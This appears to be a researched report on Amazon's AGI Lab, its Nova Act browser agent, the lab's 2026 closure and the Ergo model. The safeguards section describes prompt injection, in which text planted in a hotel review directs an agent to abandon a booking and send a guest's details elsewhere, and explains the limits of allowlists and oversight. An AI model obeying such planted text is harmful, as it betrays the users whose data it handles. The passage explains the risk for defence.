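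Browser tasks were not necessarily easier. *ClawBench* (2026) tested eight general models on everyday online tasks. Software recorded each agent's actions and its final request to the website, and an AI judge decided whether the agent had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result on Steel.dev's list, at 33.3%. Claude Mythos 5 led HealthAdminBench, another browser test, at 51.9%.

*WebRetriever* (2026) reported even lower scores, averaging 21.1% on basic navigation. Giving the agents operating instructions for the sites raised the average to 29.2%, and the best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 45.2%. This test mixes general requests with professional ones on specialist websites. It also includes models from 2025, so it is a better guide to how much scores vary between tests than to what the newest agents can do.

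Neither ClawBench nor WebRetriever included Nova Act, so it is hard to say how the agent compared with its rivals by mid-2026. A customer choosing between Nova Act and another agent would have had to run its own trial, which AWS recommended anyway because websites and instructions vary so much from one business to another.

By November 2026, strong open-weight alternatives were also available. Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng released three NorthCUA models for desktop and browser work, along with the software that runs them. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the largest has 397 billion parameters and outperformed the trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 on two grounding tests and on OSWorld-Verified and WebArena-Verified, which test whole tasks on the desktop and the web. The company's training method resembles the lab's, with executable tasks, automatic checks and practice in the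 same software that later runs the agent.

### What customers did with it

Amazon Leo gave the most detailed account of Nova Act in use, in the conference talk that Kazuya transcribed. Before launching its internet service, Leo wanted to test its website and mobile apps thoroughly. Its staff wrote tests in plain language, such as "the user clicks the submit button", and software turned them into Nova Act commands. Nova Act couldn't operate mobile apps, so Leo wrote its own connection to them.

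After Nova Act performed a test, it saved the page, the clicks and the reasoning, and ordinary code then repeated the same actions. These replays were three times as fast and, according to Amazon, cost nothing in AI use. If a page changed and the replay failed, Nova Act performed the test again and saved a new recording. Re-recording keeps the tests up to date, but it could hide a fault if the agent finds a way around a broken button and records that route instead.

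Leo went from prototype to regular use in five weeks. By then it had 200 test scenarios with 3,600 checks. The team estimated that it had saved about 60 days of developers' work and was saving another 30 each month.

Hertz similarly used Nova Act to test creating, changing and cancelling car reservations. A senior director there told Amazon that work that used to take weeks now took hours, and that the company was delivering software five times as fast.

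1Password, which makes a password manager, wanted its browser extension to log people in to any website, but every site arranges its login pages differently. Nova Act visited the sites and worked out how to reach the login form. On the language-learning site Duolingo, it identified "I already have an account" as the way to the form. Another agent checked the findings, so any mistakes it caught did not reach users. The extension then followed the stored instructions on the user's own device.

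The startup Sola used Nova Act and other models to automate office work such as reconciling payments and updating medical records. Sola ran hundreds of thousands of workflows a month. One agent divided each job into smaller actions, gave them to Nova Act and checked the results. Sola's co-founder said this kind of system could be nearly 100% reliable on core workflows.

Leo, 1Password and Sola all added their own checks or used ordinary code for the parts that had to work every time. This let them use an agent with a 90% success rate for jobs that needed a higher one, so their results reflect a good deal of engineering besides Nova Act. The figures also come from customers featured in Amazon's publicity, and Leo is part of Amazon.

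Amazon also used Nova Act in Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, to complete tasks on websites that offered no suitable API. It demonstrated this with Thumbtack, a site for hiring people to do household jobs. Amazon did not publish how many requests Nova Act handled for Alexa+ or how often it succeeded.

### Safeguards

According to Amazon's guide to the kit, developers could have Nova Act involve a person in two ways. The agent can send a screenshot to a reviewer, who approves or rejects the next step, or it can let a person take over the live browser with their own mouse and keyboard, for instance to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. Developers have to build either option into their own programs. AWS recommended human checks for sensitive work such as financial transactions, so in the car-rental example the agent might fill in the booking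 and wait for approval before paying.

AWS also limited tasks to 100 steps and browser sessions to 30 minutes. The developer kit blocked file uploads and access to local files unless the developer allowed them. Developers could also tell the agent in the prompt to stay on a particular site, in addition to adding the function that checks web addresses. The function is the stronger protection because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it may not stop the agent from opening a forbidden page in the first place.

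These limits are especially important because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a web page that a model treats as an instruction. A hotel review might contain a sentence telling the agent to abandon the booking and send the guest's details to someone else. AWS said in *Nova Act SDK security* that it had trained Nova Act to deflect such attacks but could not guarantee that it would deflect all of them. A list of approved websites restricts where a hijacked agent can act next, but it doesn't block malicious text that may be in a comment or search result on a site the developer trusts.

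AWS therefore advised developers to monitor Nova Act and review its actions, especially when it read content written by the public. However, Amazon's launch post told developers that once an agent was working there was "no need to watch it perform each action".

Customers could also misuse Nova Act deliberately. AWS reported that it blocked 96.4% of harmful requests in an internal test that included fraud and weapons, so about one in 28 got through. AWS also designed the service to refuse to open suspected phishing sites. It gave no comparable figure for prompt injection, so customers could not tell how often the training against it failed.

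## When and why did Amazon close the lab?

Amazon closed the AGI Lab in the week of 20 July 2026, less than eight months after it began charging for Nova Act. It probably did so to put more of its researchers and computing power behind a single general model. Amazon has not explained the decision in detail, so this conclusion rests on its broad statements about focus, what unnamed employees told reporters, and the order of events.

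### The week of the closure

The first news was of job cuts, which Amazon made in its AGI organization on Wednesday 22 July. Reuters' *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (2026) described them as part of a series of smaller cuts that followed a much larger one in January. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, quoted a company spokesperson who said Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers", which meant "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization". By the next day, Amazon had still not confirmed how many jobs it had cut or where they were based, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026).

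The Information then reported that Amazon was closing the lab, and a spokesperson confirmed it to GeekWire the same week. Amazon called this the closure of its San Francisco AGI site and said its frontier model research would continue under Abbeel.

The cuts reached well beyond the lab. Outlook Business' *Amazon cuts jobs within its artificial general intelligence unit* reported that employees in two other parts of the organization, AGI data services and AGI information, wrote on online forums that they had lost their jobs or were otherwise affected. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026) reported that the cuts also affected people who worked on model customization and on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a general model after its initial training. All of this comes from the employees' own posts. Amazon has not provided a list or a total,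 so nobody outside the company can say what share of the cuts fell on the lab.

Millward reported that Amazon offered its US employees 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding work, transitional health cover and a possible severance payment. They could also look for other jobs inside the company. If the 90 days began on 22 July, people who found no other job would have stayed on the payroll until about 20 October, even if they stopped working in July.

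### No formal date in August

A closure like this can leave a legal record with a later date. According to the City and County of San Francisco, California requires employers with 75 or more staff to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Employers must send the notice to employees and to state and local authorities, and several websites collect these filings.

One of them, *US WARN layoff notices*, lists a single Amazon notice from August 2026, covering 121 jobs in Washington State. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* that the largest group, 49 employees, worked in one building in Bellevue, near Seattle. The most recent California notice in the dataset is from 30 January, almost six months before the lab closed.

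WARN Firehose's *Amazon Layoffs & WARN Notices* lists a filing for 84 jobs at an Amazon site in San Francisco. The filing almost certainly belongs to the company-wide layoffs in January, because it appears among Californian filings that the other dataset dates to 30 January, though its size is very close to the lab's peak of about 80 people. WARN Firehose's newest Amazon filing, for a warehouse in Florida, dates from 16 July, so its list may stop too early to show a notice for the lab.

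The lack of a notice is weak evidence, because these collections have gaps. *US WARN layoff notices* omits the San Francisco filing for 84 jobs, and it could have missed a later one too. Amazon may also have dismissed too few people at the site to require a notice, if enough of them found other jobs in the company. July 2026 is the right date for the closure, because there is no August filing for San Francisco and no announcement of the day the office shut.

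### The reorganization of December 2025

Amazon had changed the management of its AI work seven months earlier. On 17 December 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy announced that Rohit Prasad, who had run the AGI organization since its creation, was leaving. On 2 December, Amazon had announced four new Nova models, the paid version of Nova Act, and Nova Forge, a service that lets companies build their own variants of Nova by adding their data early in training (Amazon, 2025).

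Jassy explained the new structure in a memo to staff, which Amazon published. He put Peter DeSantis in charge of a single organization for AI models, custom chips and quantum computing. DeSantis had been at Amazon for more than 27 years. He had led the launch of EC2, the service through which AWS rents out computing power, and had overseen the company's data centres and chip designers. Jassy expected an advantage from developing models, chips and cloud software together. DeSantis was now responsible for the AGI Lab and had to weigh it against much larger and more expensive projects.

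In the same memo, Jassy appointed Abbeel to lead "our frontier model research team (the team that builds the base model)". A base model is the general model from which a company makes more specialised versions, such as the customised Nova 2 Lite that Nova Act ran on. One team therefore built the base model and another adapted one for browser work, although Abbeel had helped to announce the lab and worked closely with it. Jassy did not mention the lab or Luan. He wrote that DeSantis would share the rest of the organizational design shortly.

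This memo is the best evidence for when Frontier Model Research (FMR) began. Jassy wrote about the team as though it already existed and was getting a new leader. In *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, Faisal (2026) wrote in early December 2026 that Amazon had assembled FMR 11 months before, which points to January 2026. The two accounts can both be right if Abbeel took over an existing team in December 2025 and built it up in the following weeks. On either account, FMR was more than six months old when the lab closed, so press reports in July that called it a "new effort" could mislead readers into thinking that Amazon created it to replace the lab.

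### The end of most Nova development

On 28 July, six days after the job cuts, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its main Nova models. These were the high-end models Nova Premier and Nova Omni, the video generator Nova Reel and the image generator Nova Canvas. Existing customers could keep using them. Some employees called this status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*.

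Amazon said it would keep Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Forge and Nova Act. It has continued to develop at least one of these, since its guide to the range now lists Nova 2.5 Sonic.

Much of the coverage mixed the company's statements with those of Business Insider's unnamed sources. They differ mostly in how much they reveal.

| Subject | What Amazon said | What insiders told Business Insider |
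|---|---|---|
| The four Nova models | The range changes with customers' needs | Amazon had begun to phase them out and no longer gave their development priority |
| Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Forge, Nova Act | They would stay | |
| Staff and computing capacity | It was focusing on what mattered most to customers | Both were moving to Abbeel's group |
| AI models in general | Still among the most important things it was working on | One new frontier model had become a top priority |

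In MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026), a spokesperson also presented the changes as routine and said that Amazon helped customers move from older models to newer ones. That is normal practice in the industry, but it does not explain the change to Nova Omni very well, because Amazon had introduced Nova Omni only the previous December.

Many outlets published the insiders' account, but all of them repeated one report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* carried a Reuters summary of it, and *Amazon overhauls AI strategy* attributed the same facts to the same source. Wilkins credited Bloomberg, which would have been a second source, but his link leads to Business Insider. The release of Ergo in December confirmed the central claim, that Amazon was preparing one large model under Abbeel. The claim that people and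 computing power moved to that project from other teams still depends on the insiders.

### Did Amazon merge the lab into FMR?

There are some reasons to think it did. Abbeel was involved with the lab from its first day and ran FMR when it closed. The insiders described talent moving to his group, and the lab's staff could apply for other jobs at Amazon. FMR was also building a model for agent work, so it had a use for people who had trained agents.

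But Amazon announced the closure as part of a round of layoffs, not as a merger. The spokesperson who confirmed it said that frontier model research would continue, as one would say if the cuts had spared a separate team. Dismissed employees who "explore other roles" have to find and get those roles. In a merger, Amazon would more likely have moved the group together under a named manager, and it would have had good reason to say so while newspapers were reporting that it had shut an AI lab.

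The public evidence suggests that Amazon shut the lab rather than merging it into another team, though individual members may have joined FMR afterwards. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* may have added to the confusion with the phrase "folding it into fresh layoffs", which a reader could take to mean a merger.

### Computing power for one model

The insiders' report suggests that Amazon most plausibly closed the lab to focus its resources. According to The Next Web, DeSantis concentrated talent and "scarce compute" on fewer projects after Prasad had spread them across text, image and video models.

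Amazon can still be short of computing power for its own research, even though Herrera put its planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. AWS rents computing power to other companies, and it cannot rent out a chip while an Amazon researcher is using it for an experiment. Customer demand is high. The Next Web reported commitments of $138 billion from OpenAI and more than $100 billion from Anthropic.

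Agent training needs a lot of this capacity, because the model attempts each task many times and processes a new screenshot after every click. The founders' promise of ample computing power for each researcher would have been harder to keep once another team had priority. Amazon has not published how much the lab used, so outsiders cannot calculate how much capacity FMR stood to gain.

Saving on salaries is a much less likely motive. If each of 80 people cost Amazon $1 million a year, which is a guess, the total would be $80 million, or less than 0.04% of the capital spending planned for 2026.

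Amazon's statement about "sharpening our focus" fits this explanation, though companies say much the same about most layoffs. The sequence of events is better evidence. Amazon gave Abbeel the base model in December, stopped developing several other models in the summer and released Ergo four months after closing the lab. The explanation doesn't account for why Amazon dismissed specialists in agents while it was building a model for agents. It could have moved the whole team to FMR. Perhaps DeSantis and Abbeel thought a general model could learn to operate software without a separate group, but neither has said so publicly.

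### Weak results

Wilkins blamed "sustained failure" and argued that Amazon's models had flopped. The Next Web argued more specifically that Nova never became widely known, that its models cost a lot to run for the value they returned, and that cheaper rivals added to the pressure.

Doubts about Amazon's AI predated the cuts. In October 2025, Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, put AWS in "last place" in the AI cloud race, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025). Leaked documents had also identified critical flaws in the delayed new version of Alexa, which Prasad's organization worked on. Jassy's memo was more favorable, crediting Prasad with twelve models that tens of thousands of companies were using.

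Amazon had published good results for Nova 2 Lite as well. The model equalled or beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on 13 of 15 tests, GPT-5 Mini on 11 of 17 and Gemini Flash 2.5 on 14 of 18. Amazon selected these comparisons, and all three rivals are small, cheap models. Amazon could therefore have offered good value among cheap models while being in a poor position at the high end. Its decisions in July are consistent with this, because it kept Nova 2 Lite and stopped work on Premier, its high-end model.

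So weak results may well explain the end of Nova Premier, but they are a weaker explanation for the lab's closure, since Amazon kept the lab's product, Nova Act, while it was dropping others. If DeSantis had considered Nova Act a failure, he could easily have dropped it too. Nova Act had also finished ahead of GPT-5 in the outside record of whole tasks, a respectable result for a model built on Nova 2 Lite.

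A milder version of the argument is more convincing. General models improved quickly at computer use between 2025 and mid-2026. A company can justify a separate agent team if its specialised model is clearly better than the general ones, and Nova Act did not have a clear lead even in 2025. The lab would therefore have been an obvious place to take people and chips from, however good its research was.

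### Departures and outside investments

Prasad, the lab's main sponsor, left at the end of 2025, and Luan, its founder, left in February 2026. The Next Web treated these exits as the first signs of the closure. By July, more than a dozen of the people who came from Adept had also left.

The timing only partly supports this. The lab kept publishing research until at least 27 May, three months after Luan left, so his departure did not stop its work. His absence may have made the lab easier to close, because nobody of the same rank was left to argue for the original plan. It's also possible that Luan left because he saw where the December reorganization was heading. In that case, the reorganization would explain both his departure and the closure.

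Amazon may also have closed the lab because of its investments in other AI companies. The Decoder wrote that Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI could exceed $100 billion. Both companies make agents that operate software through the screen, and in 2025 both had results comparable to or better than Nova Act's. Amazon profits from their success through its shares and the computing power they rent from it, so it needed its own agent less than a company without such partners would.

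However, Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic when it founded the lab in 2024. The talks about a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Fortune mentioned in December 2025, were new, but if good partners made Amazon's own models unnecessary, it would have had no reason to spend 2026 building a large model like Ergo. The investments made the lab easier to close, but they don't explain why Amazon did so that July.

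### Did Amazon leave the frontier race?

In the week of the closure, The Next Web concluded that Amazon had stopped trying to build the most capable AI itself. It cited the loss of two leaders and the lab, the modest impact of Amazon's models, and the company's large investment in Anthropic.

The inference depended heavily on the lab's name. The article described the lab as a team "to chase human-level AI" and only later mentioned that its job was to make AI agents more useful to businesses. The lab adapted models for browser work, so its closure is little evidence of whether Amazon will keep building the models themselves. Another team, FMR, built those models, and the article did not mention it.

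Amazon denied that it was retreating, and The Decoder agreed that the company was not leaving the AI race. By late July, The Next Web still used the word "retreat" but described Amazon as betting on one competitive frontier model. Amazon's denial is weak evidence on its own, since few companies would admit to giving up. The release of Ergo, a frontier model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December is much stronger evidence, because a company that had abandoned large models in July could hardly have had one ready by then.

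In Amazon's own comparison on software tasks from its businesses, Ergo beat the other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but finished well behind the newest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. That is a narrower aim than building the most capable model, and to that extent The Next Web was right about Amazon's direction.

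## What has happened to Nova Act since the closure?

AWS was still selling Nova Act five weeks after Amazon closed the lab, and no retirement notice has been found since. There is little sign that Amazon is improving it. The only newer model is an undated preview, which probably dates from the lab's last months.

### Sold, maintained or improved

Amazon said in July that Nova Act remained available and in use, but that doesn't establish whether the company is still maintaining or improving it. A company can keep selling a product just by leaving the service switched on. Maintaining Nova Act requires fixing faults, closing security holes and keeping up with new versions of Chrome and Python, while improving it mainly requires training a better model.

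Good evidence indicates that Nova Act stayed on sale. In late August, AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026) still explained to new users how to build and deploy an agent. It listed the service as available only in Northern Virginia, as at launch. On the developer kit's page, online that same week, Amazon asked users to report bugs and mentioned no end date. The guide refers customers to a separate page for prices, so the latest known price is the $4.75 an hour that AWS charged in late July.

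AWS set no end-of-life date for Nova Act, which The Next Web listed among the products Amazon was keeping. AWS normally sets such a date when it retires a model. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reported that AWS had classified Nova Premier, Nova Canvas and Nova Reel as legacy models that would reach end of life in September 2026. Premier's date was 14 September, less than seven weeks after the news that Amazon was winding it down.

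Improvements to a model are also usually documented, and the change log in the Nova Act guide lists none. It has four entries: the first edition in December 2025, two additions in March 2026 and one in April. They cover activity logs, permissions, a glossary, advice on writing instructions and data export. Amazon also kept the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, and AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* describe an update to it from May 2026. In Amazon's internal tests, the updated model made 88% fewer speech errors of the kind that garble a phone number or an address.

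### Updates before and after July

The developer kit has the most clearly dated history, because Amazon publishes each version on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. Amazon had published 37 versions there by mid-May 2026.

| Period | Versions of the developer kit |
|---|---|
| 31 March to June 2025 | 16 |
| July to September 2025 | 6 |
| October to December 2025 | 6 |
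| January to March 2026 | 6 |
| 1 April to 17 May 2026 | 3 |

After a busy first few months, Amazon released about two versions a month until the end of April. Luan's departure in February did not obviously slow the work, since four versions came out in March and April. But this count ends two months before the closure, so it can't show whether the pace dropped afterwards.

In May, Amazon told developers that the function for checking web addresses controlled which ones the agent "can visit". By late August, it had corrected the documentation to say that the function controls the addresses where the agent can "perform actions". This is only a small clue to what happened after the closure, since Amazon may have made the correction before then.

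AWS may also have raised the limit on steps per `act()` command. The August guide lists a limit of 200, while AWS had elsewhere listed 100, but one of these documents may be out of date.

The most important clue is the change in the preview model. When the paid service started, every model name that a developer could choose led to version 1.0. By 26 August the preview name led to version 1.1, so Amazon had produced at least one new version in the meantime. The name for the latest stable version still led to 1.0, which had been released almost nine months earlier.

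AWS did not list version 1.1 in the guide's change log, so the log is incomplete, and the lack of entries since April doesn't prove that all work stopped. Still, version 1.1 was more likely the lab's work, because the August guide came only five weeks after the closure, which is a short time for a new team to train, test and release a model.

There is strong evidence that Amazon has continued to sell Nova Act since the closure, but evidence that it maintained the product extends only to the summer. There is no evidence that it has improved Nova Act since the closure. Amazon may have released another version of the development kit or the model in the autumn, but if so, it gave the release little publicity.

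### Who runs it now?

Amazon has not named the team that took over Nova Act. GeekWire reported that the service would continue but did not say who would run it. The developer kit's page gives only a general email address, nova-act@amazon.com, which was already listed as the kit's author in March 2025.

According to the August guide, Nova Act's code is split between two GitHub accounts. The developer kit and its extension for code editors are in AWS's account, while the worked examples and the software for involving a person are in an account called "amazon-agi-labs". AWS sells the service under its own terms, so an AWS product team most likely maintains it. The old account name isn't evidence that anyone from the lab is still involved, because companies often keep such names to avoid breaking links.

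It is just as unclear whether anyone is still training the model. In August, Amazon was still collecting screenshots and other data from developers who used free API keys, "to develop and improve our services". This data would be useful for training, but collecting it doesn't show that training continues. Amazon has not mentioned any group taking over the lab's gyms for Nova Act.

### Nova Act at re:Invent

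AWS made Nova Act generally available at the 2025 re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. The 2026 conference ran from 30 November to 4 December, and its main theme was agents. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the company was building "the technological foundation for the agentic era" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*).

Nova Act does not appear among the main launches described in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026), which included Ergo, a new chip system, an OpenAI security model and a service called AWS Greenlight. It could have featured in the conference's many smaller sessions and minor updates. But if AWS had a much better version ready, a week devoted to agents would have been the natural time to announce it.

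Greenlight addresses a problem that the lab also worked on, how to make agents trustworthy. A company writes rules for its agents in ordinary language, and the service converts them into fixed rules that the agents cannot get around. Garman told the audience that people who can't trust agents will use them only for small tasks, much as Luan had argued in 2025. The lab mostly trained its model to make fewer mistakes, while Greenlight limits what an agent can do when it makes one, whichever company's model it runs on.

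### A browser for agents

AWS sells several other products that help agents operate software, but they are not Nova Act's successors. The closest to Nova Act is the browser tool in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents. Bedrock is the AWS service that rents out AI models from many companies.

The browser tool runs a browser on AWS's computers, so customers do not have to run one themselves. In a Nova Act process, Nova Act's model still decides what to click, and the developer kit works in this remote browser. The tool can save cookies between runs, so an agent may not have to sign in again each time.

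AWS (2025) already treated Nova Act and the browser as separate products in July 2025, when it announced that Nova Act worked with the "Genesis Browser Tool", apparently an early name for the browser. The kit connects through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a common way for programs to control Chrome, so another company's agent could in principle use the same browser. Nothing public suggests that the lab built the browser.

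Nova Act depends more on AgentCore than the reverse. The quick way to deploy a Nova Act process is to use AWS's tools, which package it and run it on AgentCore. If AWS retired Nova Act, AgentCore could still run its other agents.

### Desktops for agents

Many companies still depend on desktop and mainframe software that a browser agent can't reach. Since June 2026, AWS has offered agents a way to use this software through WorkSpaces, its cloud desktop service. WorkSpaces for AI agents gives an agent its own desktop, where it can use applications as a person would.

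*AWS re:Invent 2026* (Kerravala, 2026) describes the controls that AWS added in November. An agent can sign in on behalf of a particular employee and then has only that employee's permissions. A preview feature turns the agent's screenshots into a video with a written account of what it did, so an auditor could, for example, watch how an agent entered a wrong invoice.

The day before the conference, AWS also previewed an agent inside each employee's own WorkSpace. Administrators choose which Bedrock models it can use for each type of employee, so it does not depend on Nova Act's model. WorkSpaces for AI agents mainly provides the desktop and its controls, and the customer brings the agent.

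Kerravala argued that governance is the harder part of getting a company's agents out of trials, and that the model is rarely the obstacle. He thought a managed desktop already has the sign-ins, rules and records that an agent needs. If he is right, AWS can sell useful products for agents without having the best computer-use model. The lab's joint training reflected nearly the opposite view. WorkSpaces lets customers change the model and keep the desktop, which is more convenient, but nobody has trained the two together.

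### AWS Quick

AWS Quick is an assistant for office workers that searches a company's files, messages and databases, and can carry out tasks. Thakkar (2026), the AWS vice-president in charge of the product, says in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* that companies including 3M, Allianz and BMW use it.

On 30 November AWS added documents, spreadsheets and presentations that people and agents can edit together. An agent can update a sales forecast when a colleague closes a deal, or suggest a change to a slide after a customer sends an e-mail. The agent gets much of its information through direct connections to other programs. Its visible cursor is there to show colleagues where it is working.

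Adept and the lab taught agents to use software made for people, whereas AWS is building Quick's office software to suit agents. That approach works well for a new spreadsheet in Quick but doesn't help with an old insurance portal that has no API, where a browser agent is most useful. There is no evidence that Quick runs on Nova Act or grew out of the lab's work.

| Product | What it provides | Which model chooses the actions | Evidence that it came from the lab |
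|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Act | A browser agent | A custom version of Nova 2 Lite | Amazon credits the lab |
| AgentCore browser tool | A browser hosted by AWS | Nova Act's or another agent's | None |
| WorkSpaces for AI agents | A cloud desktop for each agent | The customer's own agent's | None |
| Agent in an employee's WorkSpace (preview) | An assistant on the desktop | Bedrock models the company selects | None |
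| AWS Quick | An assistant for office work | Not specified | None |

Members of the lab may have moved to some of these teams and taken ideas with them, which would not appear in a product announcement. But AWS can evidently expand its agent business without building on Nova Act.

### How long AWS will support the model

The more immediate concern for a company that already uses Nova Act is how long its process will keep working. In late April, the software directory DepScope counted 79,719 weekly downloads of the developer kit. Automated systems often download a package again each time they run, so there are far fewer customers than downloads, but the count suggests a fair amount of real use.

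All of these users depend on a model that only Amazon can run. The developer kit has a permissive open-source licence, so customers could keep using and repairing it without Amazon's help. If Amazon switched off the model, the kit could still open a browser, but it would have no way to determine where to click.

AWS promises to support each stable model "for at least 1 year". Version 1.0 came out on 2 December 2025, so if the year runs from the release, the promise expired on 2 December 2026, during re:Invent. AWS may still support the version, but it could now announce a retirement without breaking that promise.

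The guide describes in general terms what would happen next. AWS can mark a model as deprecated, which lets existing processes use it "during a migration period" of unspecified length. AWS can also mark a model as legacy, which means existing processes still work but the model gets only critical updates and no new features.

"Legacy" is a more urgent status on Bedrock, where a model entering that stage gets an end date and most models have six months left, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. An earlier policy, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, guaranteed at least 12 months on Bedrock from a model's launch. Nova 2 Lite launched in December 2025, so it is also at or near the end of its minimum period. AWS could withdraw Nova 2 Lite from Bedrock and still keep the custom version running for Nova Act, so the guide's one-year promise is more relevant than Bedrock's rules.

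Customers can choose a fixed version of the model or let AWS move them to the latest stable one. A fixed version is safer for a process that has taken weeks to tune, because a new model may behave differently on the same page. Letting AWS choose keeps the process from stopping suddenly when AWS retires an old version. As long as 1.0 is the only stable version, both options give the same result.

Versions of Nova Act's development kit go out of date faster than the model does. Amazon released version 2.3.18 on 18 November 2025 and had stopped supporting everything older than 3.0 by May 2026. A customer who installed 2.3.18 when it was the newest version lost security updates within six months.

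### Who looks after the safeguards

A safeguard can weaken even if nobody changes it. For example, attackers keep inventing new prompt injections, and a model has no training against them until someone retrains it. The browser and other software that the kit relies on also need security updates. DepScope listed 34 such dependencies in April.

AWS's published safety results date from the launch. In late July, the document that reports them still applied to the service "as of December 2, 2025", although AWS had said there that it would evolve with customer feedback. The 96.4% figure for blocked harmful requests therefore describes the December service, and developers can't assume it also holds for the preview of version 1.1.

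Customers are responsible for other safeguards. AWS recommends a ready-made system that alerts a supervisor by e-mail or Slack when the agent needs approval. Customers install it in their own AWS accounts, using code from the "amazon-agi-labs" page. If Amazon stops updating that code, the system may keep working for a long time, but customers will have to find and fix any faults.

### Moving to another agent

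Switching from Nova Act would be easier than its dependence on Amazon's model suggests, because much of a Nova Act process is written in plain English. For example, a car rental company might use Nova Act to test its booking page every night. Any browser agent could interpret the instruction to rent a small car between two dates. The company could also keep the ordinary code that types in passwords and checks the final price, and perhaps the AgentCore browser.

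A customer switching to another agent would have to rewrite the parts of its code that connect to Nova Act, such as the `act()` commands, web address checks, requests for human approval and error handling. It might also have to replace hints that suit one model. For example, Amazon suggests telling Nova Act to press Enter if it has trouble finding a search button, but a different agent may struggle with the calendar instead. Switching is simpler for customers that replay recorded runs, as Amazon Leo does, because most runs don't need the model at all.

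Testing the replacement reliably would take many trials. If a new agent completes 27 of 30 trial bookings, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. At three minutes each, 200 trials take ten hours of agent time, which would cost $47.50 at Nova Act's price. The staff time needed to check the results and rewrite the instructions would cost more.

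Customers can prepare for this while Nova Act is still running. By default, AWS only temporarily keeps the record of each run, which includes the instructions, screenshots and the agent's responses. Since April, its guide has explained how customers can save these records permanently in their own storage. A customer could then use them as real cases for comparing a new agent with the old one. The records would be hard to recreate once the service had gone.

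## Did the agent research go into Amazon's single frontier model?

The first version of Ergo did not include the lab's central skill, operating software by looking at the screen, because the model accepts only text. The lab's training methods and practice tasks may still have helped produce it, since most of them also work without images, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

### How Ergo works

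Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, but uses only 55 billion of them for each token of text. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, explains that this design, a mixture of experts, divides a model into smaller networks and activates only some of them at a time. A larger model can hold more knowledge and skill, and this design avoids much of the extra computation that using every parameter for each token would require.

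According to *深拆 Amazon Ergo* (Zheng, 2026), each token passes through 64 layers. Every layer except the first contains 256 small networks, called experts, and one shared expert that is always active. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

These experts hold about 1.08 trillion parameters, nearly 98% of the total. Each token uses eight of every 256 experts, or about 34 billion of those parameters. The shared experts add 8.5 billion, and the attention components, which relate a token to earlier ones, add 9.7 billion, bringing the sum to about 52 billion. The first layer and the components that convert text to numbers and back presumably account for the rest.

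Each layer has to combine the eight outputs into one. It multiplies each output by a weight from the router and adds the results, which can go wrong if some experts produce much larger numbers than others. Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of 0.05, but the first output has a size of 2 and the second a size of 100. They contribute 1 and 5, so the expert with the smaller weight dominates. Ergo's designers therefore bring each output to a comparable size before the weighting:

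*y* = *g*₁*N*(*E*₁) + … + *g*₈*N*(*E*₈)

Here *Eᵢ* is an expert's output, *N* is the rescaling (which includes a factor learned for each expert) and *gᵢ* is the router's weight. Rescaling after weighting would cancel the weight.

Ergo can work with about a million tokens at once. Software agents need a large context because the files they open and the error messages they receive accumulate during a task. In a conventional design, every layer stores data about every earlier token. In Ergo, every fourth layer (16 of 64) can look back over the whole task, while the other 48 look back only 512 tokens. According to Zheng, this reduces the memory needed for a million tokens from about 128 GiB to 32 GiB. However, only 16 layers can directly look up something from early in the task, such as a limit in the original instructions.

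The savings in computation do not make Ergo small. Whoever runs it has to keep all the experts in memory, because any of them may be needed for the next token. The smallest official version takes up 626 GB and requires at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). (Amazon's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows a count of 598 billion parameters. The site apparently counts each pair of compressed parameters as one.)

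### How Amazon trained it

Developers usually train a model like Ergo in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and finish tasks. Agent research matters most in post-training, but Amazon's published figures are mainly about pre-training.

Before training the full model, Amazon trained a series of smaller ones and measured how their prediction error fell as computing power increased. It then extended the curve to predict the full model's error. Zheng reports that the prediction was very close. On code that Amazon had kept out of training, the predicted error was 0.1562 and the actual error was 0.1559. On documents, the figures were 0.4311 and 0.4301.

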